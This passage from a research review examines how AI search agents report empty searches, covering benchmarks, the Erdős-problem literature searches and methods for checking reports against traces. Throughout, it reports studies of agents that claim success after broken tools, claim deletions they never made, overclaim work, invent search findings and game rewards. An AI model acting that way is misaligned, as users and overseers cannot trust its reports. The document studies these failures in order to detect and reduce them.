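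Showing agents the ledger's evidence entries during the search helped some of them. For an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, the rate of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Tongyi's underverified rate barely changed, from 52.1% to 51.4%.

Ko and colleagues looked only at candidates that the agent accepted. The opposite mistake, rejecting a relevant study without enough evidence, can lead to a false "nothing found". The ledger could help with this mistake too. If the agent rejected a study because it couldn't tell whether the patients were randomised, the entry would be "unknown" rather than "refuted", and the report should list the study as a near miss.

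Agents also add conditions when a question is vague. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the period, place or population from research questions and gave them to three deep research agents. The agents tended to fill the gaps with assumptions from their training, and often didn't ask the user even when they noticed something was missing. Their answers met the user's needs less well, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before. The same could happen when a search finds nothing. If someone asks whether a drug has had a trial and the agent looks only for trials in adults, its report that it found none may be accurate and well sourced but answer a narrower question. The agent should therefore state how it interpreted the question.

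### Agents that keep searching a failed source

Some agents have the opposite problem and keep querying a source long after it has stopped being useful. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required two facts from a small collection of paragraphs, and allowed them eight actions. In some runs, the researchers replaced every search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question.

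When the researchers asked whether each result was useful, the agents called 97% to 100% of the replaced results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers made it answer from what it already knew, it got 114 right.

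Telling the agents how many actions they had did not make them respond to the evidence. The smaller models waited until their last action to answer. With the limit doubled to 16, they waited for the sixteenth, and success did not improve. A software rule that forced the agent to answer after five consecutive useless results worked better, raising every model's success when a source had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without help, and it still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

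Current agents might describe a search as thorough when they spent their whole budget on a broken tool. The record should therefore include why the agent stopped searching and at what point the results stopped being useful.

The rule needs to change for searches where the thing sought may not exist. Every question in the experiment had an answer, and the model sometimes knew it. In the drug example, an agent that answered from memory after five useless results would be guessing. It would do better to run a positive control and try another source. Agents don't always try another source, though. When Zhang and colleagues offered a working backup tool, two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result, but Llama 3.1 8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action.

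### What the laboratories report

Digital Applied (2026) describes an evaluation from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the report released with the model. Models summarised a coding session that had left tests failing and features unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 misled the user in 75.5% of its incomplete reviews, or 40% of all its runs. The two tests measure different things. A failed test leaves an error message in the session that the model only has to repeat, but to report an unread file, the agent has to compare what it read with what the user asked for. An empty search is more like the unread file, so the low rates in Anthropic's test are weak evidence that Fable 5 would report one accurately.

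Other accounts of Anthropic's cards are also mixed. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. According to the commentary *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 886 internal sessions with the later Mythos 5 and found that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it can recognize as false. The instructions a company gives its agent could therefore affect whether a customer gets an honest account of a search.

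Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested it in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI emphasises improvements in respecting security boundaries and staying within authorised scope, but a model could improve on both and still describe its searches inaccurately.

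Agents may also hide obstacles. Smyth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Guo and colleagues used broken tools, missing files or decoy sources to make tasks impossible. The agents concealed the problem and reported success. If a search agent does this after a database times out, the user will wrongly believe that the search was completed and found nothing.

### What products disclose by default

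The table compares three kinds of product with the disclosures a reader needs. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, built an agent called Owl to answer "has anyone done this before?" Edison, its commercial spin-off, now offers it as Precedent. "Not established" means that none of the studies discussed above measured the point, though a company's documentation may cover it.

| Disclosure | General deep-research products | Owl, now Precedent | Coding agents |
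|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Citations to the pages used. Pages searched but not cited: not established | Not established | On request, 19.6% of reports on incomplete reviews disclosed the gap. By default: not established |
| Queries | Not established | Not established | Recoverable from the trace. In the report by default: not established |
| Failed fetches | GPT-5 Pro disclosed one file it couldn't open. Usual practice: not established | Not established | Not established |
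| Estimated recall | Not established | Not established | None in the 17 scope statements that Smyth and colleagues quote. Usual practice: not established |

Citations are the best-documented disclosure, but they show only which pages support the answer. A reader of an empty result needs to know which pages and databases the agent checked without success. Citations can also be wrong. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) reports citation accuracy of 66% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 5% for Perplexity Deep Research. Current versions of these 2025 products may do better.

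The empty column for Precedent is the most important gap, because "no" is one of the two main answers to the question Precedent was built for. The seven novelty checks that Liu, Zhao and colleagues audited gave only a verdict with reasons, but this is weak evidence about Precedent, which is a separate product. Before relying on a "no" from Precedent, a researcher could test whether it finds several obscure papers they know exist.

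A coding agent's trace contains most of what the reader needs, but the agent's final message may contradict it. Users can compare the two if the product shows them the trace, although few will do so for 221 files. The software around the agent could compare them automatically and add a line such as "175 of 221 files read" to each report.

### Few tests score the wording of a negative

OverclaimBench scores claims about which files an agent read, DeepSearchQA scores lists, and the ledger scores support for positive answers. None of them checks whether a statement like "no such trial exists" claims more than the search supports. CROWN-QA tests the choice between "no" and "unknown", but it supplies the evidence in a short text, so the model doesn't need to search. SilentProbe recorded what models told users after a false zero, but only for one field in one database. *Partial Evidence Bench*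 (Tallam, 2026) covers agents whose permissions limit the evidence they can retrieve, which is closer to the problem of hidden database rows.

It is also unclear whether the OverclaimBench rates would be higher or lower for web searches. They could be lower because the web has no known total, like the benchmark's "all 221" files, that an agent can easily claim to have reviewed. They could be higher because the agent has no file list to check for what it missed, and the user has a harder time catching a false claim. The benchmark's prompts also asked for the scope of the review, so the results don't show how much an agent would report without being asked.

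The most useful missing figure is how often an agent's "nothing found" is correct. To measure it, researchers could ask each question with and without the one relevant item in the collection, as in the audit of novelty checks, and compare the wording of each answer with the trace. "I found none in these two databases" would pass with or without the item if it matched the trace, but "none exists" would fail unless the agent had good reason to believe the collection was complete.

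## AI literature searches on the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand unsolved problems. Since 2025, people have used AI tools to look for published solutions to them, and have publicly recorded many of the searches that found nothing. Later searches found solutions that some of these had missed, which gives a rare chance to study what a search overlooked and why.

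### What "open" meant

Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the Erdős problems on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Each problem has its own page with a status, usually "open" or "solved". At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems were open.

The label "open" on an Erdős problem roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Readers could easily take it to mean that nobody had solved the problem, and it gave no sources, queries or date for the search. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before finding that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title,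 "On a problem of P. Erdős", was little help to someone searching for it.

In October 2025, Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to check every open Erdős problem. They gave it a link to each problem or a screenshot, and told it to search for a solution even though the problem was labeled open. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. The references were generally accurate and easy to check.

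Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his site meant only that he hadn't seen a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post. He had treated "we know of no solution" as "no solution exists", the same mistake agents make with an empty result.

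Some of the ten solutions were hard to find with ordinary searches. Erdős and a colleague posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, too many for most people to sort through. A 1984 paper solves a more general version of problem 515 but mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief aside between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

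### The negative searches on Tao's wiki

After these results, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began to report AI searches that had found no solution. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution. Tao also set up a wiki to track what AI had contributed to the problems. In early January 2026, the wiki included a table of AI literature reviews that gave the tool, date and outcome of each search, but not the queries or sources. Many outcomes read "No significant results found".

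The table also showed that searches finding no proof were unreliable. AI searches had missed known proofs for problems 333, 367, 434 and 707. For problem 481, a search on 1 December 2025 missed a proof that another search found on 3 December. The literature barely changes in two days, so the difference must come from how the searches were done. If readers had been given both sets of queries, they could have seen whether the second search used better terms or was just luckier.

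*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* also describes a similar case involving a question about error-correcting codes. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 to solve it, and GPT-5 eventually produced a proof that they believed was new. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof almost three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session what it knew about the question, it found Alon's paper. In the first conversation, they had asked for an answer rather than for earlier work, so a report of that conversation should not have implied that anyone had searched the literature.

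Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were trying to be careful with Problem 333, but they missed a 1977 paper by Erdős. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof they had obtained from GPT-5.2 and wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" an AI had solved an Erdős problem on its own for the first time. Within hours, another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

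A team at Google DeepMind had known about the 1977 paper for weeks, since its agent found it in early December. The team was still checking its other results and had not yet published any of them, so an outsider could not have learned about the find from any search.

### How nine new results became four

From 2 to 9 December 2025, a DeepMind team ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems still marked open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). An automated checker kept 212 of its answers, and mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these.

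| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Aletheia had identified existing solutions in the literature for five of the 13 problems. The rest needed a human search for earlier work, which was the longest and hardest part of the project. At one point, the researchers believed that nine results were new. They had reduced the number to five when they published in January 2026, and they reduced it to four in a revised version on 5 February. Each reduction was made because earlier work was found in the literature, not because of an error in the mathematics.

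Feng and colleagues had not anticipated how hard it would be to establish which results were new. They call their initial classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", because further searching could show that a result classified as new was already known, but was unlikely to do the reverse. They also find it plausible that mathematicians had discovered the remaining results years ago and never thought them worth publishing, which no literature search could rule out.

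Outside experts overturned some of the labels. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn noticed that Aletheia's answer to part of problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted on Bloom's site the previous November, under problem 367, which asks almost the same question. This is a good reason to ask specialists before announcing that a result is new, and to report whether anyone asked them.

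Aletheia's log showed that it had never opened van Doorn's comment, which was also too recent to be in the model's training data, so the researchers classified the answer as an independent rediscovery. They were less confident about problem 1089, because a log doesn't record everything a model learned in training. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that answers the problem, but it repeatedly mentioned that paper's sequel, and the researchers suspect that it reproduced the answer from its training.

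### Where the earlier answers were

The table lists seven problems that already had an earlier answer, or most of one. In each case, someone found the earlier work after an AI search had missed it, or after people had announced or provisionally accepted an AI result as new.

| Problem | Where the earlier answer was | Why it was easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 281 | A 1936 paper by Davenport and Erdős | It answers the problem only in combination with another theorem |
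| 333 | A 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman | Its theorem is about finite sets, and the problem is about infinite ones |
| 397 | A 2012 test for choosing China's mathematical olympiad team | It was a competition question |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post | It covers most of the argument but not all of it |
| 707 | A 1947 paper by Marshall Hall | It is a passing example, published decades before Erdős posed the problem |
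| 935 | A 2025 comment on Bloom's site | It is under a different problem number |
| 1089 | A 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai | It is a passing remark, and they seem not to have known that it answered Erdős |

A list of the sources searched would have helped with problems 397, 659 and 935, because their answers were not in research papers. "I found no solution in journals or preprints" would have been true for all three, and readers would have known that nobody had checked competitions, blogs or comments. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces problem 397 to the third question on the first day of the Chinese test, a question that one person had called "too easy" in an online discussion.

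The other four answers were in papers, so the queries mattered more. Someone who searched for the wording of problem 333 would probably not have found a theorem about finite sets. Checking papers that cite the problem would not have worked either, since the 1977 paper came out before Erdős posed it. If the wiki had listed the queries, a specialist could have seen that they all used Erdős's wording and suggested searching for the more general theorem.

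Problem 281 also shows why a novelty claim needs to specify what is new. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports. Someone then traced the result to 1936. The AI's proof differs from the older one, so "I found no earlier proof by this method" could still be correct even though "nobody had solved this problem" was wrong. People also announced an AI-assisted result on Problem 1026 as new and later found it in the literature.

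None of these searches came with an estimate of recall, but one could be made using Bloom's site, which listed 483 solved problems in January 2026. Someone could give an agent a sample of these problems, block its access to the site, and count how many of the known solutions it finds. The ten solutions from October 2025 would be an especially hard test because mathematicians had overlooked them. They would suit only models trained before then, since newer ones may remember the answers. A wiki entry could then read "No solution found; the same search found 6 of 10 solutions that people had missed", with real figures in place of these invented ones.

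### Why these counts don't give a recall rate

GPT-5 found ten published solutions among roughly 700 open problems, but nobody knows how many existed. Its recall was 83% if there were 12 and 10% if there were 100.

In December, DeepMind's Aletheia identified five more solutions that were already in the literature. If all five problems were on the site when GPT-5 searched it, GPT-5 had found at most 10 of 15 existing solutions, or 67%. The true figure is probably lower, because both searches could have missed other solutions.

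Capture-recapture can't estimate the total from these two searches, because it relies on the overlap between them, and here the overlap had to be zero. By December, Bloom's site no longer listed GPT-5's ten problems as open, so Aletheia never received them.

Feng and colleagues' results contain one figure that looks more like recall. Of the 13 problems that Aletheia answered correctly, nine had earlier solutions, and Aletheia had identified five of those nine, or 56% (exact 95% interval, 21% to 86%). But the researchers had asked Aletheia to resolve the problems by any means, not specifically to search for earlier work. The figure also leaves out every problem that Aletheia answered wrongly, including any whose published solution it failed to find.

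Selection also affects the wiki's negative entries. An entry is overturned only if someone keeps searching, and people are more likely to keep searching when AI has just claimed to solve the problem. Some of the entries that still stand are correct, and some have not been rechecked. Dividing the known misses by the number of entries would therefore give a minimum error rate at best.

Tao (2026) warns of a related bias in reports of AI's attempts to solve problems, because people seldom disclose the attempts that fail. The Decoder describes a database of such attempts on the Erdős problems with success rates of one to two percent. Those rates are for problem-solving in early 2026, and newer models do better. The same bias would affect literature searches if people posted only the references they found. Tao's wiki avoided the worst of this bias by recording searches that found nothing, although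 it did not include the queries.

### How later projects deal with earlier work

In August 2026, Bloom's site still listed 652 problems as open. The research group Epoch AI worked with Bloom on a benchmark of 68 conjectures drawn from these problems, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean can check that a proof is correct but not that it is new, so the benchmark needs another way to guard against forgotten solutions.

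Its main defence is the choice of problems. Bloom picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, and most of them have attracted a great deal of attention for decades, so specialists have had good reason to look for solutions and to notice one if it appeared. "Open" is therefore much stronger evidence here than it was for an obscure problem that Erdős mentioned once. Adamczewski and Bloom go slightly too far when they write that an open problem has no complete solution in the literature. A search can support only their later statement that no proof was known as of August 2026.

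The benchmark also gives the agent no internet access, only a fixed collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. This prevents the agent from copying a newly posted solution, although the solution could still be in a model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore suggest that researchers comparing future models leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends.

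The First Proof project uses questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research without publishing the proofs. A model can't have copied those proofs, but the organisers still have to consider whether someone else published an answer. Their referees assess correctness, novelty and the accuracy of citations.

Epoch AI (2026) reported that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026. It gives every solution a date after June 2026, the latest published training cutoff among the models it had tested. So far, Epoch AI lists no forgotten solution to any of the 17, whereas nine of the 13 problems that Aletheia answered correctly had one. Feng and colleagues attribute the "open" status of their 13 problems to obscurity rather than difficulty, which would explain much of the difference.

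## Checking an agent's report and training agents to write better ones

Anyone with an agent's trace can check whether the agent described its search accurately. Developers can prevent some false reports by changing what a search tool returns when it finds nothing and which answers earn a reward in training.

### Comparing the report with the trace

A reviewer of an empty search needs to make three comparisons.

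| Comparison | In the drug example | What would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sources named and sources opened | The agent names MEDLINE, Embase and ClinicalTrials.gov | The trace has no successful call to one of them |
| Queries claimed and queries sent | The agent claims 14 queries under three drug names, with no date limit | The trace has 14 wordings of one name, or the tool added a date limit |
| Failures logged and failures disclosed | The agent discloses four refusals by the Japanese registry | The trace also has an Embase query that timed out |

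A reviewer can check the sources and queries in a report by looking for each one in the trace. To find undisclosed failures, the reviewer has to start from the trace, because the report doesn't mention them. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent that ran out of queries while cleaning up a Gmail account. The agent deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

Software can check part of an agent's report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, matched claims to logs from 5,851 coding sessions. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule checked whether that name appeared in the log. For a claim such as "I did not modify the config", they reversed the rule, so the claim passed only if no log entry touched the file. The same test could check a search agent's statement that it did not search a certain registry.

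The rules settled 45.2% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the others. A person checked a sample of 99 claims the model had judged and found 63 unsupported, but the model had passed 37 of those. Because of such leniency, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

A stronger model with more specific instructions can check reports much better. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by hand and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. They then built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and checks each one for common kinds of error, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program.

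| Instructions to GPT-6 Astra | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| Check each claim for the listed kinds of error | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the lenient model judged only the claims that the rules could not settle. But the table compares two ways of instructing the same model, and it suggests that a reviewer should ask about particular claims rather than whether a report looks honest.

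One case that Yang and colleagues describe closely resembles a false empty result. An agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". After seeing that the tool had checked 236 files, the agent reported "All clean." The line it saw would have been the same if the checker had found errors, and a later check did find one.

A reviewer shouldn't treat every omission as suspicious. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the final report mentioned about one action in eleven, and readers wouldn't want to read about the other ten. But omitting a failed search of a main source matters, because the failure changes what the empty result means.

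The trace also can't show the query that the agent should have sent, and a silent failure looks like a normal response. The log may also lack the detail a reviewer needs. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 398 pairs of agent runs in which one run fulfilled a duty and the other broke it. When they removed one kind of evidence from the logs, such as whether an agent had received a message, 328 of the pairs became identical, so no reviewer could tell which run had fulfilled the duty.

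### Scoring the search behind a "no"

An agent can describe its search truthfully and still have searched too little to answer "no". Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, tests for this with questions about a simulated company, such as whether anyone wrote a review after a certain incident. In the part of the test called the Silence track, each question comes with a list of places that the agent has to check. Software compares the list with the trace and calculates

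$$S = 0.3\,S_{\text{answer}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{search}}.$$

An agent that says "no" without looking scores at most 0.3, even if it is right.

In one example, the question was whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared on the company's internal wiki on a certain day. The page existed and was one of eleven items on the list, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro never opened it and answered that there was no such page. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search, or 0.191 overall. Two other language models, which saw only the question and the agent's answer, gave that answer 0.9 and 0.85. One of them praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki software). An unsupported "no" can therefore convince a judge that has no trace of the search, though the example doesn't show how these two would have done with one.

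Across all 39 Silence questions, the same model's answers averaged 0.359 when it could search and 0.487 when it had no tools and could only guess. The difference is about five questions and could be chance, but the result is still poor because searching should have helped.

The test depends on the list of places the agent is required to search. Flynt's software drafts its requirements by monitoring the agent's work, and a person then corrects the draft. If the agent never uses a relevant system, the list will omit that system unless the person notices. For the drug question, a medical librarian could list the main databases and registries, but nobody could list every website that might mention a trial.

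### Certificates of negative evidence

A reviewer may also want proof that the agent went through everything it retrieved. Yu and colleagues built CAVERT, a system that checks the logs of cooperating agents. It can check, for example, whether an agent cancelled an order after losing approval for it. To conclude that the agent never did, CAVERT has to establish that the log contains no cancellation.

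A language model reads the log one page at a time. If it finds no cancellation on a page, that is a result about that page only. Software issues a certificate of absence for the whole log when three conditions hold:

1. The review covered every event in the log.
2. Every page has a completed review that found nothing.
3. The log includes the deadline for the cancellation.

A single positive or uncertain page blocks the certificate. In a worked example with a one-page log, CAVERT concludes that an agent broke a rule. Changing the number of completed page reviews from one to zero invalidates the certificate and changes the verdict to "undetermined".

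In the CROWN-QA experiment described earlier, the model filled in its own certificate and often got the coverage wrong. Here software does the counting, so the model can't report a skipped page as reviewed, though it can still misread a page. Yu and colleagues also point out that reviewing a whole log doesn't show that the log captured everything that happened.

The drug agent could use the same method for screening. Its software would allow the sentence "none of these 420 records is a qualifying trial" only after logging a decision on each of the 420. That would rule out skipped records, but it wouldn't show whether the queries had missed any trials.

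CAVERT as a whole gave the right verdict on 87.1% of 720 runs, compared with 80.6% for a language model that received the same rules. It did worse when the researchers removed evidence from a smaller set of logs. In 76 of those cases, the remaining evidence was not enough to decide whether a violation had occurred, but CAVERT answered "no violation" in 25 of them. The certificate guards against one kind of unsupported negative claim, that a required action never happened, but the system can still make others.

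### A search tool that can refuse

An ordinary search tool returns its closest matches even if none of them answers the question, so a failed search looks like a successful one. *Search Engines Never Say No* tests what happens when the tool reports that it found no answer.

The experiment used 557 factual questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered every question twice, first with the index intact and then with a filter that removed the articles that held the answer and any other passage containing it. The agent could search up to eight times. With the filter on, the right response was "unknown" unless the agent remembered the answer. The researchers scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents saw with the filter on and found none that contained an answer.

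In some runs, the tool withheld its passages and returned a short refusal. The main version said that there were no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. A longer version also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". For comparison, other runs kept the ordinary tool, but the agent's prompt told it to answer "unknown" if the results contained no supporting evidence. The table shows how often each agent abstained when the answer was missing, averaged over the two sets of questions.

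| Agent | Ordinary tool (%) | Ordinary tool, instruction in prompt (%) | Refusal with explanation (%) | Refusal with explanation and suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | Not tested | 14 | Tested on one set only |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
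| Search-R1 | 0 | Not tested | 1 | 5 |

For the two Qwen models and Haiku, the explained refusal raised abstention from 24% to 84% on average. Wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Accuracy on the answerable questions did not change, but the design guaranteed this, because in these runs the tool refused only when the answer was missing.

The researchers tried five wordings. These are the averages for the same three models:

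| What the tool returned | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24.4 |
| Ordinary passages after a low-confidence warning | 29.2 |
| An empty list | 79.4 |
| A bare code for "null result" | 79.5 |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7 |
| The code, an explanation and a suggestion to try again or answer "unknown" | 92.5 |

The warning had little effect because the agents could still see the passages and tended to use them. With the ordinary tool, agents copied words from an irrelevant passage in 65% of their wrong answers. A tool that has found nothing reliable should therefore withhold its weak matches, or at least keep them out of the first response.

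The empty list worked nearly as well as the explanation, but that may not hold for questions about whether something exists. An agent asked who founded a company has no name to give if it sees an empty list, so it may admit that it doesn't know. But if the question is whether a trial exists, an empty list suggests the answer is "no".

### Agents that answer anyway

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the refusals and answered from memory. With the explained refusal, they were right 39% of the time without having seen any supporting passage. They were wrong about 43% of the time, although the automatic scoring somewhat overstates errors. The instruction in the prompt worked better for them than any refusal, raising abstention from about 1% to 17%. For developers using these models, the prompt is the better place for the rule, but they should still expect most answers to come without evidence.

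If an agent searching for a drug trial recalls one that the databases did not return, the user would want to know. The agent should present it as an unconfirmed lead from memory, so the user doesn't mistake it for a search result.

Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, abstained in less than 1% of cases after the explained refusal. Its average number of searches rose from 2.9 to 4.6 on one set of questions and from 3.5 to 5.2 on the other. But in 72% of the runs that then ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. After four refusals in a row, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius."

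### How well a tool can detect its own misses

The refusals in these tables came from a perfect detector, because the researchers knew which answers they had removed. A schema can catch a malformed query, as in the SilentProbe experiment, but it can't show whether a valid query missed the answer, so a real tool can only estimate this.

*Search Engines Never Say No* also tested realistic detectors. The one that needed the least compute used only the pattern of relevance scores in the search results. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, this detector refused on about 27% of the questions whose answers were missing and on 6% of the answerable ones. Abstention rose only from 14% to 26%. The most sensitive detector, which used a language model to judge whether each passage could support an answer, refused on about 66% of the questions with missing answers but also on 31% of the answerable ones.

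A false refusal is a serious error when someone is asking whether a trial exists, because the tool would hide a trial it had found. An agent could open the withheld passages before it reports an empty result. The log should also record a refusal as the tool's guess, separately from a search that matched no records.

The test questions were a narrow selection. Only 257 of 2,837 questions in one set passed the filters, which removed any question whose answer appeared in many places. Gaps in real collections, such as outdated records or private data, may be easier or harder to detect than those in the tests.

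### Why training discourages "unknown"

Search-R1 behaves this way because of how it was trained. Developers train many search agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Search-R1 earned a reward only if its final answer matched the correct one.

Suppose an agent has a chance $q$ of guessing correctly, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "unknown" earns $r$. Guessing earns $q$ on average, so abstaining pays only if

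$$r > q.$$

When $r$ is zero, even a one-in-a-thousand guess is better than "unknown", and the agent has no reason ever to abstain.

In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 80 questions by comparing a Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained to search using a reward for correct answers. They told both models to write "I don't know" if they couldn't solve the question. Training raised overall accuracy from 41% to 51%, but the share of "I don't know" answers fell from about 19% to 4%. The trained model attempted more questions, but its attempts were right only slightly more often, 53% of the time compared with 51% before training.

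The simplest remedy is to give "I don't know" a fixed reward, but this can fail badly. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a model with no earlier training in search a reward of only 0.05 for refusing, and the model ended up refusing 99.9% of questions and answering none correctly. A model that can't yet search well gets little reward for trying but is rewarded every time it refuses, so it probably never practised enough to learn that searching could bring more reward.

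### Rewarding abstention only when it is justified

Liu and colleagues designed a reward that is harder to exploit. The model attempts each question eight times. "I don't know" earns 0.5 only if none of the eight attempts is correct, which suggests the question is beyond the model. This reward is off for most of early training, so the model first learns to search. It is turned on fully once accuracy stops improving, except on questions where the model still produces many different answers.

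With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 51.7% to 57.8%, averaged over four benchmarks, but accuracy over all questions fell from 51.7% to 50.5%. In a test with a smaller model, when a fixed reward of 0.5 replaced the method, the model answered "I don't know" to 53.1% of questions and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 30.6%.

To find out whether the refusals were reasonable, the researchers gave the refused questions to a similar model trained only for correct answers. It failed all five tries on about 77% of them but answered the other 23% correctly at least once, so some of the refusals came too early.

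The method in Zhang and colleagues' paper sets a separate reward for each question. They first estimate the probability $p$ that the model answers it correctly. Leaving aside a lower limit on $p$, the starting reward for refusing is

$$R = 1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ makes refusing less attractive. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the setting that worked best, refusing earns 0.45 on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.02 on one that it gets right 90% of the time. By this formula, refusing pays better than answering only if $p$ is below about 25%. The training program then lowers the reward whenever the model refuses more often than expected, and raises it when the model refuses less often.

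The researchers applied this to a model that had already learned to search from 5,000 examples. The model then refused 19.2% of questions, up from 1.2%. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

Both studies used Qwen2.5 models, which are small and old by late 2026, and searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues allowed only three searches per question. The results show that a carefully designed reward can teach a small model when to abstain with a modest loss of accuracy, but neither study tested an agent that makes 50 searches on the live web.

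### Training models to confess

An agent may not report that it skipped a database, because admitting the gap makes its answer look worse. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the admission from the answer. After the model answers, it is instructed to write a confession, a second report that lists what it was supposed to do, whether it did each thing, and where it was unsure. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a shortcut.

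OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, not just those where it broke an instruction, so if the model broke instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

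In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a scoring model that was easy to fool. The model being trained learned to exploit it, and its answers became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than making up a false story that has to convince a judge.

A search agent's confession could list each planned source and whether the agent searched it. This should help with shortcuts the agent knows it took, such as stopping after one page of results. It would help much less with a misspelled drug name or a search that failed silently, because in almost all the cases where the model in OpenAI's tests failed to confess, it was confused or had not noticed its mistake. The work was also a small proof of concept on a model that is now more than a year old. Confessions also reveal shortcuts without preventing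 them.

### Will agents search less?

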